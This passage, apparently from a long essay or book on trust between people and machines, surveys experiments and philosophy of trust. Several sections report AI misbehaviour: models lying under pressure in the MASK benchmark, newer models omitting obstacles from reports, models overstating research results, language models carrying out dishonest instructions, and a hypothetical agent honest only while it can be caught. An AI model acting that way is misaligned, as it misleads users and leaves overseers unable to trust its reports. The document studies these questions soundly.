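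"Exploitation" may be too harsh a word. The AI agent in the first experiments had no use for its points, and nobody else received them, so a player who took 100 points harmed no one. On that view, it is more remarkable that a third of second players gave up 60 cents for the sake of a program. When Karpus and colleagues told some later participants that the AI was earning money for an institution, they still took advantage of it in the trust game. This only partly answers the objection, because people may care less about an unnamed institution than about another player. In *Exploiting the machine* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025), the artificial agent played for a particular person. In single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, people cooperated with it as often as with a person, contrary to the earlier result. Over repeated rounds they cooperated with it less, and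 were more likely to defect when they expected it to cooperate, even though a person would bear the loss.

One explanation is that people treat machines as outsiders. In *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion*, de Melo and Terada (2019) found that people readily divide players into humans ("us") and machines ("them") and cooperate less with the machines, though cues about a machine's culture can change this. Karpus and colleagues doubt that this explains their own results. People usually cooperate less with outsiders because they expect less cooperation from them, but participants in their study expected as much from the AI as from a human. They suggest instead that we repay other people because we think they have given something up for us, and that we do not believe a machine has done so.

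Culture seems to matter too. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues repeated the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*. As second players in the trust game, 56% cooperated with the AI and 66% with a person, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the prisoner's dilemma the rates were almost identical. The researchers conclude that exploitation of cooperative machines "is absent in Japan". Their data cannot show this, because by their own calculation the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one they observed. They have stronger evidence for a difference between countries, since 56% of Japanese second players in the trust game cooperated with the AI, compared with 34% of American ones.

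The players in both countries took part by 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and their AI partner could not talk. Later experiments with machines that can talk have been more encouraging. In *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2022), about 60% to 80% of participants proposed cooperation, committed themselves to it and then cooperated when their partner did the same, whether that partner was a human or an AI. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) tested language models with different personalities on 1,152 people. Only the models with a "fair" personality drew as much cooperation as human partners. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), in which 126 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with GPT-5.2, also found high levels of cooperation.

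In a repeated game, even a selfish player may cooperate to keep the other side cooperating, as the incentive view predicts, so these results do not show that people feel obligated to machines. A trust game played only once better tests whether someone will repay a machine when there is nothing to gain, and in America most players did not.

PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) reports experiments in which people trusted each other less once they knew that an AI was acting for the other person. The AI may make it harder to know whose intentions one is depending on.

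### What people feel when a machine lets them down

Fewer experiments have addressed the betrayal test, which concerns feelings. After their trust game, Schniter and colleagues asked participants to rate their emotions on a five-point scale. The researchers expected players who lost money to be as frustrated after playing with a robot as after playing with a person, but less angry, because anger is a response to someone who has shown too little regard for us.

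Senders got angrier the more they lost, whoever the receiver was, but loss and anger were more closely linked when the receiver was human. On a standardised scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the link was 0.60 for a human receiver, 0.42 for a robot playing for a person, and 0.28 for a robot. Similarly, gratitude rose much more steeply with the amount returned when a person had decided to return it.

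This fits the view that people hold other people responsible in a way that they do not hold machines. However, the contrast with frustration is less clear than the researchers suggest. The link between low earnings and frustration was also weaker with the robot (0.33, against 0.59 with a person), and their claim that it did not differ rests only on the difference not being statistically significant. People may have reacted less strongly to everything the robot did. This robot could also hardly have betrayed anyone, because it made no promises and chose its returns at random, so anger at it was more like anger at bad luck.

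The evidence about guilt is clearer. Senders who had sent little to another person tended to feel guilty about it, as did those who had sent little to a robot playing for a person, though less strongly. When the robot played for nobody, the amount they sent made no difference to their guilt. People's guilt seems to be almost entirely about what happens to the person the robot plays for.

Karpus and colleagues found that Americans who took advantage of a cooperative partner felt less guilty if the partner was an AI. On a scale from 0 to 6, their guilt averaged 0.7 for an AI and 1.5 for a human. Japanese players who took advantage of an AI averaged 2.5, and felt about as bad as those who had done it to a person. This may be why more of them cooperated with the AI. The researchers mention evidence that Japanese people are more likely to believe that robots can feel pleasure and pain, but only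 speculate that this explains the difference. If it does, what people feel they owe a machine depends on whether they think anything matters to it, which is close to the question that divides the philosophers.

People may also withhold trust because they fear feeling betrayed, a tendency psychologists call betrayal aversion. Someone may accept a one-in-ten chance of losing money by bad luck, yet refuse the same chance of losing it because another person cheats. INSEAD Knowledge's *Could More Human-Like AI Undermine Trust?* applies this idea to AI, describing a theory that people trust a simple machine mainly because they trust its designer. According to the theory, the more a machine seems to think and choose for itself, the more people trust or distrust the machine itself, and the worse they expect to feel if it fails them. Making an AI seem more human could therefore raise trust by making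 it look capable and kind, but also lower trust by making its failures look like betrayals.

This model is theoretical. Schimmelpfennig's result is compatible with it, since two opposite effects might have cancelled out and left the amount people sent unchanged. But we would equally expect the same result if a name and a friendly tone had no effect on trust. To test the theory, an experiment would have to measure how much people dread betrayal by each kind of machine, separately from how likely they think betrayal is.

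### Whether people are honest with machines

Alain Cohn and Michel Maréchal, two of the researchers behind the study of lost wallets, worked with Tobias Gesche to test whether people are as honest with machines as with other people. In *Honesty in the Digital Age* (2022), they had people toss coins in private and paid them according to the results they reported, so people could cheat without anyone being able to prove it. People cheated about three times as much when they reported to a machine as when they reported to a person, whether or not the machine had human features. In a second experiment, where people could choose, dishonest people preferred to report to a machine.

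Cheating took the same money from the researchers whether participants reported to a person or a machine, so only the audience differed. Those who reported to a person were especially reluctant to claim an unlikely run of luck, which suggests that they cared how they looked to a stranger who could do nothing to them. This supports Hume, who listed shame among the reasons people tell the truth. Ordinary honesty may depend a good deal on having someone there to feel ashamed in front of. The employees who returned lost wallets had no such audience when they decided whether to write to the owner, but they could think of a particular person whom their dishonesty would hurt.

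Lying *through* a machine differs from lying to one because the victim is still a person. USC Viterbi's *When Bots Do the Negotiating* (2020) describes studies in which people accepted more deceptive tactics when a virtual agent negotiated for them than they would normally use themselves. Everett and colleagues cite a dice experiment in which people were more likely to cheat if they could leave the decision to an algorithm whose workings they could not see. The machine lets people feel that they did not quite do the cheating themselves, rather than making the victim matter less.

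Older research suggested that people treat even simple computers with some courtesy. In the 1990s, Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues argued that "computers are social actors", meaning that people apply social rules to them without thinking. In one experiment, a computer taught participants some facts and tested them, and the participants then judged how well it had done. Those who gave their verdict on the same computer were kinder than those who gave it on a different one, as if to spare its feelings. Reeves and Nass popularised this work in *The Media Equation* (1996), and designers of robots and chatbots have drawn on it ever since.

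Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (2023) and found that people were no kinder to the computer that had taught them. Heyselaar suggests that people apply social rules to a technology only while it is new. If so, people may also become less polite to chatbots as they get used to them. But a chatbot talks, remembers what the user has just said and replies to it, which a desktop computer in the 1990s did not, so it gives people more social cues to respond to. Everett and colleagues still take the research on computers as social actors to show that people apply social expectations to machines. The failed replication does not refute this for chatbots, but it does make the original experiments weak evidence for it.

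### Which parts of trust carry over

People are fairly willing to trust machines. They talk about trusting AI, judge its morals as well as its performance, expect it to cooperate, and risk about as much money on it as they would on a stranger. They are much less willing to be trustworthy toward machines. Many who would repay a person keep a machine's money, feel less guilt about doing so, and find it easier to lie to a machine. Japan is a partial exception, at least in games. Trust between people usually involves both trusting and being trustworthy, since someone who expects honesty today will have to provide it tomorrow. With machines, people may expect honesty but feel little need to return it.

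People seem to act as though a machine cannot be wronged, which philosophers who think we can only rely on machines might welcome. But those philosophers claim that a machine cannot wrong *us*, and the experiments provide much less evidence about that. Anger followed losses less closely when a robot caused them, but it did not disappear, and the robot had made no promise to break. In a more informative experiment, an AI assistant would promise to return each player's money, then keep some players' money to finish another task and lose the same amount of other players' money through a fault. If both groups were equally annoyed, they would only have been relying on the assistant. If players resented the broken promise more, and resented the assistant and not just the company that made it, they would have been trusting it in the full sense, whether or not philosophers thought they should.

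## Whether the expectation of honesty holds when machines speak

Levine's case for believing people by default depends on most of them being honest. Machines are not necessarily honest, and people now read a great deal of machine-written text. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) reports that about a quarter of American adults use chatbots daily. Whether they should believe the answers depends on how often those answers are true. A false answer may also be a reason for suspicion, depending on how it came about.

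### What it takes for a machine to deceive

Suppose the visitor's assistant tells her that the market is open, and she finds it shut. The assistant may have had a notice of the closure and hidden it because a café beside the market pays the assistant's maker a commission. It may have had no information about opening hours and made up a plausible time. Or it may have repeated last year's hours while the words "checking opening times" on the screen made her think it had just looked them up. Her false belief is the same in each case, but only the first is clearly deception by the assistant.

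In *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues count something as deception in the full sense only if the deceiver has some further goal. Such deception also requires an idea of what the other person believes, which they say language models lack. They add that a liar has to know whether his statement is true, so on their view these models cannot even lie. They call the models "bullshit" machines, using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's word for speech that is indifferent to truth. Pritchard also charges the models with this indifference.

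In their view, such machines produce "banal deception", a term they take from Simone Natale. People form false beliefs because designers have given the machine a humanlike way of talking, which encourages users to treat it as a person and believe it without much thought. This can happen even if the machine has no goal of its own.

This is a real harm, but not all of it is deception. Zhan and colleagues surveyed 220 ChatGPT users and counted oversimplified and outdated answers as deceptive. About 54% had encountered oversimplified answers, and 42% had encountered outdated ones. But a teacher who tells children that the planets move in circles is oversimplifying without deceiving them, and an old guidebook can be outdated without being deceptive. If designers know that a feature misleads people and keep it because it is profitable, the company, rather than the machine, is deceiving users.

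A machine's intention is harder to establish, but one can look for it without asking whether the machine feels anything. If the assistant gives everybody the wrong hours, it has probably made a mistake, but if it gives the right hours until the café offers a commission and the wrong ones afterwards, the falsehood serves a purpose.

### False answers and dishonest ones

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, separated honesty from accuracy by comparing what a language model says under pressure with what it says when asked neutrally. They collected more than 1,500 situations that give a model a reason to say something false. One of their facts is that the US poverty rate in 2020 was 11.4%, and a situation might ask for a press statement that would read better with a lower figure. They also asked each model about the fact three times neutrally, adding two indirect questions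 if the answer was a yes or a no. If the neutral answers agreed, they counted as the model's belief, and a statement under pressure that contradicted this belief counted as a lie. A model that gave the same wrong figure throughout was inaccurate but honest.

They tested 30 models. The ten whose rates they list lied in between 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63% (Grok 2) of situations. In many of the other situations the model avoided the question, and no model in their main comparison was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate but no more honest. Training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty, where 1 means that two rankings match perfectly and −1 that they are reversed.

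These results count against the view that language models are indifferent to truth. We would not expect a system with no knowledge of the facts to give one answer consistently when nothing was at stake and a different one when a falsehood would help. When Ren and colleagues took GPT-4o out of its role and asked whether its earlier statements were lies, its answers matched their labels in 83.6% of cases. They also found that models which preferred honest outcomes, such as returning a lost wallet with the cash intact, tended to lie less. However, they built the intention to mislead into the situations and did not test for it separately. A defender of Zhan and colleagues could say that the models were only playing a part, but the readers of a press statement, unlike a theatre audience, would not know that.

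The rates are weak evidence of how often a chatbot lies to someone who asks the way to the market, since every situation put the model under pressure. In many of them, it also lied on its user's behalf rather than to the user. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), a later paper that uses the benchmark, describes one kind of situation closer to Schneier's double agent, in which the model receives private instructions that contain the facts and encourage it to tell the user a false story.

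MASK counts only explicit falsehoods, although people can also deceive by silence. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) provides newer evidence on silence. The two new models did about as well as their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most of the company's alignment tests, and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. Someone who receives a finished-looking report will assume that the assistant found the files it needed. OpenAI says that extra instructions in its coding agent, Codex, substantially reduce these omissions. That makes them less troubling in practice, but does not show whether the models were hiding the obstacles or did not treat them as worth reporting.

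Reports of research raise the same question. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) describes a test that the research group Epoch AI published in October 2026. Researchers had recently developed a training method in which an AI system teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, and the models had to invent one as good without having seen it. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, but both overstated their results in their write-ups. A summary by Owen and Bye (2026), also titled *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, has the subtitle "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". Human researchers oversell their results too, sometimes without noticing. To test whether the models were dishonest, one would have to ask them neutrally how good their results were and compare the answers with the write-ups, as Ren and colleagues did with facts.

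When chatbots mislead voters, it is mostly through error. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports a test that the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned before the American midterm elections. The test put common search queries, word for word, to seven AI services. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. One in three of Claude's voting answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. According to McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, a story for the broadcaster NPR, Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because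 part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it had found comparable results on the web interface.

Nothing in the test suggests that any chatbot gave a wrong date on purpose. A voter who arrives a day late still loses her vote, but she was misinformed rather than lied to, and better information would fix the problem.

Other tests give different rates because they count different faults. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports a study in which nearly a third of answers about voting were incomplete or outdated. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) cites monitoring by NewsGuard, in which leading chatbots repeated false claims in response to 35% of news prompts in August 2025, up from 18% a year before. Neither figure shows that people end up knowing less. *Do chatbots inform or misinform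 voters?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found that around one in eight British voters used chatbots for answers at a general election, and found little evidence that this left people less informed. Chatbots can make mistakes without leaving people less informed, provided they are as good as the sources people would otherwise have consulted.

### Believing a mixed crowd

Suppose that 95% of people's statements are true and 80% of machines' statements are. If machines make a share *m* of all the statements someone meets, and she believes everything, the proportion of her new beliefs that are true is

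0.95(1 − *m*) + 0.80*m* = 0.95 − 0.15*m*.

This is Park and Levine's weighting of truths and lies, applied here to two kinds of speaker. The last column of the table gives the number of true statements per false one at which believing everything stops being better than ignoring everything.

| Share of statements from machines | True, out of 100 | False, from people | False, from machines | Belief pays if a falsehood does less harm than |
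|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 5 | 0 | 19 times the benefit of a truth |
| Half | 87.5 | 2.5 | 10 | 7 times |
| 95% | 80.75 | 0.25 | 19 | 4.2 times |

Believing what people say by default is still right about four times in five, far more often than judging statements by the speaker's manner. But the number of false beliefs nearly quadruples, and the default becomes unsafe for some statements that used to be safe to believe. Suppose a statement about polling day would do ten times as much harm if false as good if true. A voter can reasonably believe it without checking when all speakers are human, but not when half of them are machines.

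She does better if she can tell who is speaking. If 50 of the 100 statements come from machines, checking those 50 uncovers 10 of the 12.5 falsehoods. If she cannot tell which statements come from machines, she has to check 80 to find as many. Her old default remains sound for people, but she needs a more cautious one for machines.

The 80% figure is an assumption, and published error rates are hard to compare with it because they usually concern whole answers. Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). If each answer made ten independent claims, about 95.6% of the claims would be true, since 0.956 to the tenth power is about 0.64, the share of answers without an error. The chatbots would then be as accurate per claim as the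 people in the example.

In another respect, the calculation makes machines look too reliable, because it ignores the correlation between their errors. If two passers-by are each wrong 5% of the time, independently, both will be wrong only once in 400 times. Two copies of the same chatbot may make the same mistake, so a second copy's agreement can leave the chance of error close to the original 20%. People have always protected themselves from error by asking someone else, but this works less well when the others have all asked the same machine.

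### Cues that stop working

People who become suspicious of a speaker usually have a reason, such as seeing that the speaker has a motive to lie. A chatbot's answer may serve the interests of its maker or of whoever wrote its instructions, but the user seldom sees those instructions and may not know who has a financial interest in the answer. Manner is a poor guide to honesty even in people, and a chatbot has no face to watch and can produce a wrong answer as fluently as a right one.

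Detail is even more misleading. We tend to believe a stranger who gives the street, the turning and the name of the pub on the corner, because few people would take the trouble to make all that up. But a language model can produce an invented detail as easily as a true one. Citations can also give false reassurance. Answers in the voting test averaged about ten citations each, so a voter could not have told a careful answer from a careless one by whether it cited anything. A conflict with known facts is still a good warning, but people mostly ask chatbots about things they do not know.

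Users learn from experience, as Hume would expect. Zhan and colleagues found that people grew more cautious after noticing what they thought was deception by ChatGPT, though some of the 12 interviewees came to trust it more as they discovered how useful it was. Their greater trust is reasonable if they learned where it was useful, but less so if convenience made them forget the errors.

Users can also check machines in some ways that would not work on people. A user can ask the same question in a fresh conversation, in neutral words, and see whether the answer changes, whereas a human liar would remember his story and stick to it. Zhan and colleagues mention a lie detector by Pacchiardi and others that asks a model a fixed set of unrelated follow-up questions, which a passer-by would not stay to answer.

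### Honesty between people who use machines

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) suggests that people may be less honest when they act through machines. In its experiments, participants earned more for reporting higher die rolls. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, compared with about three-quarters when they had to write explicit rules for a machine that would report for them. Among others, who could only set the machine a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, between 12% and 16% were honest.

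The goal setting let people profit from a lie without quite asking for it. Someone who writes "report a six whenever you see a one" cannot easily think of himself as honest, but someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the machine. This fits the earlier finding that most people who lie for gain still want to think well of themselves. A dishonest employer has always needed employees who would go along with him, and some would refuse. When participants gave instructions in ordinary language, however, language models were far more likely than human agents to carry out fully dishonest ones. Explicit prohibitions reduced this compliance but usually did not end it.

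Reporting die rolls for money differs from ordinary talk, so 16% should not replace 95% in the calculation. But many real goals are just as vague. A manager who asks an assistant for "the most persuasive" sales letter may get false claims without asking for them.

People who disclose that they used AI may also be trusted less. In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann report 13 experiments in which people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI for work. Students, for example, trusted a teacher who disclosed using AI for grading about 16% less. Trust fell further when somebody else exposed the use of AI than when the user admitted it.

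The risk of exposure therefore gives people a reason to be open about using AI only if exposure is likely enough. Suppose that admitting to AI use lowers trust in someone by 16 points and being found out lowers it by 24. Hiding it then lowers trust, on average, by 24 points times the chance of exposure, so hiding is the better policy whenever that chance is below two-thirds. Detection is often less likely than that. Readers in the mixed crowd do much better if they know which statements come from machines, yet the people who tell them lose trust. This is also unfair to the honest teacher when a colleague uses the same program and says nothing. But the loss of trust is not simply prejudice, because a student may have expected the teacher's own judgement and has learned that she did not get it.

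### Telling machines the truth

People also lie to machines, and AI companies do so systematically. To test how a model behaves, they place it in invented situations, often with false information about where it is and what is at stake. They have good reasons for this, but it means a model would be right to doubt a sincere offer. *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes a remedy that a company could adopt. Forethought hopes the policy would let people make deals with advanced systems whose goals differ from ours, for instance by offering something in return for help.

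Under the draft, a company promises not to lie intentionally to a model in any text between a pair of reserved markers. The draft does not ask companies to stop inventing situations elsewhere. The company would train its models to recognise the markers, filter them out of what users type, and let only a few authorised staff use them. An officer would review every use and publish a report each quarter. The promise does not cover the mass of text from which a model first learns, which may contain the markers around false statements. A company may also test some models with false statements between the markers if it has taught those models to expect this.

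Outside the markers, the company would either make sure a model understood the policy or refrain from making it false offers of cooperation. It would also keep the data needed to compensate systems that came to harm through helping people, "insofar as that concept is applicable" to them. Forethought does not claim to know whether the concept applies, and it presents the draft as a rough note and asks for comments.

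The main difficulty is the one Reid saw in any promise of honesty. It is worse here because a model sees only what its developer shows it, so the policy itself could be another invented situation. Forethought answers that a policy published early would leave a long trail of public argument and internal records, which a capable model might recognise as too difficult or too unlikely for anyone to have faked. This seems the right kind of answer, since people also judge promises by their context. By the betrayal test, though, a model that believed a marked statement only because the trail was hard to forge would be relying on the company rather than trusting it.

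The arrangement also reverses the practice among people, who normally expect honesty and think a lie needs an excuse. Here, a speaker needs a special marker to show that it means what it says. Forethought tries to limit this reversal by saying that the absence of the markers should not normally count as evidence of deception. After thousands of invented situations, a model may still treat it as such.

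### Whether wanting trust leads to honesty

Suppose someone built an agent whose final aim was to be trusted by as many people as possible for as long as possible. It might seem that such an agent would choose to be honest, because trust takes a long time to build and one discovered lie can destroy it. Swindlers accept this risk because they need their victim's trust only until they have the money. An agent that wanted trust for its own sake would never reach a point where it no longer needed it. Being honest would also spare the agent from having to hide lies.

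In an invented example, 60 of every 100 people trust an honest agent each year. A deceptive agent tells people what they like to hear, and 80 of every 100 trust it, but each year there is a chance *q* that someone exposes it, after which nobody trusts it again. Both agents value trust in each year at 0.95 times trust in the year before. The honest agent's total is then 60/(1 − 0.95), and the deceptive agent's expected total is 80/(1 − 0.95(1 − *q*)).

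| Yearly chance of exposure | Honest agent | Deceptive agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,200 | 1,600 |
| 1% | 1,200 | 1,345 |
| 5% | 1,200 | 821 |
| 10% | 1,200 | 552 |

Even an agent with no scruples does better by being honest once the chance of exposure is above about 1.75% a year. This threshold falls as the agent cares more about the distant future, so a very patient agent would be honest even if exposure were unlikely.

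The problem with it, as the top row shows, is that deception nobody discovers also earns trust, and in this example it earns more. The chance of exposure also depends on how well the agent lies and how well people can check, and agents may lie better every year as they become more capable. An agent could be honest while people can catch it and start lying once they can't, and its long record of honesty would then make the first lies easier to believe. The example may even exaggerate the penalty for being caught, since followers of a popular politician often forgive lies they know about. And if people reward an agent for scoring well on surveys of trust, it could try to influence the surveys.

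An agent that aimed to deserve trust, rather than just to be trusted, would have no incentive to lie, because a lie makes the liar less trustworthy whether or not anyone finds out. But nobody can measure trustworthiness directly. Trainers can reward only the honesty they observe, so the question of how the agent behaves unobserved remains.

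## How trust is broken without deception

An agent that never lied could still break people's trust, because people rely on others for much more than true statements. Parents trust a babysitter to keep their children safe, and passengers who fall asleep on a train trust the strangers around them not to harm them.

Suppose Joan goes abroad for a month and Ian looks after her house. She asks him to feed the cat, water the plants and keep the place tidy. He does all of this and answers her messages truthfully. But while tidying the study, he throws out a box of old letters from her late husband, and he tells her so as soon as she gets back. He has not deceived her, but she has lost something she cannot replace. Whether he has betrayed her depends on how it happened.

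### Entrusting and its unstated limits

On Baier's account, to trust people is to let them take care of something we care about, which involves some discretion. Even a child sent to post a letter needs a little. If he finds the postbox sealed, his parent trusts him to bring the letter home rather than leave it on top of the box. Ian needs much more discretion because Joan cannot foresee what will happen in her house over a month.

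She leaves most of the limits on his discretion unstated. She never told him to keep the letters, just as she never told him to keep the piano. A full list of prohibitions would be endless, and any list she did write would probably omit whatever went wrong. Ian has to go by cues, which vary from place to place. In Greek villages and small Austrian towns, friendly postmen used to tell Baier what her mail said as they handed it over. Elsewhere this might seem like prying, but these postmen knew her plans, so when she moved they delivered her mail to the new address without instructions.

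Discretion also makes it harder to tell when someone has failed. A surgeon or a plumber who does bad work can pass it off as an honest judgement that turned out badly. Baier concludes that trust lasts only if the person trusting has some tact and willingness to forgive, and the person trusted is willing to be forgiven and to put up with some unfair criticism.

The word "entrusting" suggests that the trustor deliberately hands something over, but Joan may not have thought about the letters for years. Baier (1997), in *Response to Olli Lagerspetz*, said she had gone out of her way to cancel "the suggestions of choice and explicitness". Karen Jones also objects, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Trust*, that accounts like Baier's overlook a basic kind of trust, which terror often undermines. When people simply feel safe in the street, it is hard to say what in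 particular they have entrusted to others. Baier's account may therefore not cover all trust, but it fits house-sitting well.

### Four ways to lose the letters

In the first version, Ian puts the letters out by mistake. Joan had asked him to put out some boxes of old newspapers, and the letters were in a box of the same kind, under a layer of newspaper. He looked inside, saw only newspaper, and put the box out with the rest. Joan will be very upset, but only disappointment is fitting, because Ian took reasonable care of what she had left with him and anyone else might have done the same.

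In the second case, Ian sees that the box holds handwritten letters, but his mind is on something else and he puts it out with the junk mail. He wished Joan no harm and would have kept the letters if he had thought about them for a moment. But she was counting on him to think about such things, so she can rightly feel let down, not just disappointed. The breach is mild if Ian is usually careful, but worse if he is careful with his own papers and careless only with hers.

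In the third, he wants the shelf for his computer while he is staying there. He realises that Joan probably treasures the letters and is a little sorry about it, but he decides the space is worth more to him. This is a betrayal because he put a small convenience of his own above something he knew mattered to her.

Not every trade-off is a betrayal. Suppose a pipe bursts above the study and Ian has time to save either the letters or Joan's paintings. He saves the paintings. If Joan would have chosen the letters, she may be disappointed in his judgement, but he did not betray her, because he was choosing on her behalf and had no time to ask.

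In the fourth version, Ian does more than Joan asked. He thinks the letters are keeping her in mourning, so he throws them out to help her recover. Like Baier's babysitter who paints the nursery, he means well, but he still betrays Joan. She asked him to look after her house, and that did not include managing her grief. Goodwill theories of trust have trouble explaining this betrayal, because Ian has plenty of goodwill. The idea of entrusting explains it better, because it covers what she put in his care as well as how he felt about her.

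### Whether a foreseen harm counts like an intended one

When Ian clears the shelf, he does not want Joan to lose her letters. He would have been just as pleased if she had kept copies. He foresaw her loss and accepted it as a side effect. Someone might appeal to the doctrine of double effect to argue that this makes the loss much less serious than one he intended.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces the doctrine to Thomas Aquinas, who was discussing self-defence. Striking an attacker may have two effects, saving one's own life and killing him, and Aquinas thought the act could be lawful if the defender intended only the first. It would become unlawful if he used more force than he needed. In a later version by Joseph Mangan, a person may do something that will have both a good and a bad effect if it meets four conditions:

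1. The act is good in itself, or at least indifferent.
2. The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means of producing the good one.
4. There is a proportionately serious reason for allowing the bad effect.

The usual illustration of the doctrine of double effect is a pair of bombers. One attacks a military target, knowing that civilians nearby will die. The other kills the same number of civilians in order to weaken the enemy's resolve. According to the doctrine, the first may be acting permissibly and the second is not. Michael Walzer argued that the first must also try to reduce the harm, even if this means taking more risk himself.

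The doctrine does not excuse Ian for clearing the shelf. He arguably meets the first three conditions, but making room for his computer is not a serious enough reason, and he could have put the box under a bed. The doctrine is often misread as permitting any harm that the agent foresaw but did not intend. When the pipe bursts, he meets all four conditions. When he throws out the letters to cure Joan's grief, he fails the third, because he intends to help her by depriving her of them.

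Critics of the doctrine raise the problem of closeness. Throwing out someone's letters is so close to depriving her of them that it seems artificial to call one the aim and the other a side effect, and philosophers have not agreed on how to draw the line. The problem matters less for trust than for the ethics of killing. Baier describes the trustor as vulnerable to another's "ill will (or lack of good will)", and Ian shows a lack of goodwill when he knowingly lets Joan lose the letters for a trivial reason. This is a betrayal, though burning the letters to hurt her would be a worse one.

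Ordinary moral judgements give some extra weight to intention. In *Many Labs 2*, Klein and colleagues (2018) repeated an experiment about a runaway train that will kill five people. About 71% of participants thought it permissible to divert the train so that it killed one person instead, but only 17% thought it permissible to push a man in front of it. These cases differ in more than intention, since pushing someone is also more violent than diverting a train. In a more closely matched pair of stories, 64% accepted the death as a side effect and 53% accepted it as a means. Much of the first gap therefore probably comes from something other than the distinction between means and side effects.

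### The chairman and the environment

People's judgements about what someone intends are not neutral. In *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, Knobe (2003) describes giving 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two versions of a short story. In one version, a company's vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. The other version is the same, but with "help" in place of "harm".

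The chairman's aim and indifference are the same in both stories. But 82% of those who read about the harm said he had harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of those who read about the benefit said he had helped it intentionally. Knobe found a similar pattern when 42 people read about a lieutenant who cares only about taking a hill. When his order moved soldiers into the line of fire, 77% said he had done so intentionally, compared with 30% when it moved them out. On a scale from 0 to 6, participants in the two experiments gave the harmful agents an average of 4.8 for blame and the helpful ones only 1.4 for praise.

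The result has held up well. FORRT's *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language* lists two successful replications. In the larger one, part of *Many Labs 2*, the difference between the two stories was 1.75 standard deviations, compared with 1.45 in the original. Other researchers have found the effect in several languages and in children. At least one attempt failed: in *Examining the replicability of the knobe effect*, Rasouli Manesh gave 416 Iranian students 16 newly written stories and did not find the pattern in any of them. Because both the stories and the population were new, we cannot tell which explains the failure.

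Researchers disagree about the explanation. Knobe suggested that people apply the word "intentionally" more readily to effects they think are bad. Fred Adams and Annie Steadman proposed that people do not believe the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, but say so because denying it would seem to excuse him. If that is right, the effect should disappear when people can blame him in another way. Matthew Lindauer and Nicholas Southwood reported in 2021 that it did. Their participants tended to agree with a sentence saying that the chairman "didn't intentionally harm the environment" but did so knowingly and deserved blame.

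But people might accept that whole sentence just to endorse its second half. Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler tested this in *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?* by asking 67 people to rank four statements, one for each combination of intention and blame. About 52% ranked first the statement that he harmed the environment intentionally and was to blame, and 21% the statement that he was to blame but had not harmed it intentionally. Both statements let them condemn him, so the need to condemn him does not explain their preference. The sample was small, but a second study with 250 people supported the same conclusion.

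Two other explanations bear more directly on trust. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes the work of Kevin Uttich and Tania Lombrozo, who think people respond to the breaking of norms in general, moral or not. This makes sense if people are trying to learn what someone is like, because knowingly breaking a norm reveals more about a person than happening to comply with it. Oda, in *Is the Knobe Effect due to Error Management?*, suggests that seeing an intention behind an act helps us predict what the person will do next. We lose little by wrongly suspecting a harmless person, but we may suffer again if we overlook a harmful one.

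Knobe's finding is a problem for double effect. If we call a harm "intended" partly because we already disapprove of it, we cannot use the intention to show that the act was wrong. The finding is less of a problem for judgements about trust, which depend on how much the trustee cared. The chairman's indifference explains why people blame him for the harm and why they give him no credit for the benefit. Knobe's stories do not show how people would judge a chairman who cared about the environment and went ahead reluctantly.

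### When apology and denial work

After a failure, the trustor has to decide whether to trust the same person again. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) studied how an accused person's reply affects this decision. They asked 200 students to play a manager hiring a senior tax accountant, and showed them a filmed job interview. In it, the recruiter says that people at the candidate's last firm accused her of filing a tax return that understated a client's gains. Some students heard that she had not known the tax rules (a failure of competence), and others that she had done it deliberately (a failure of integrity). She then either apologised, taking full responsibility and saying it would not happen again, or denied the accusation and blamed office politics.

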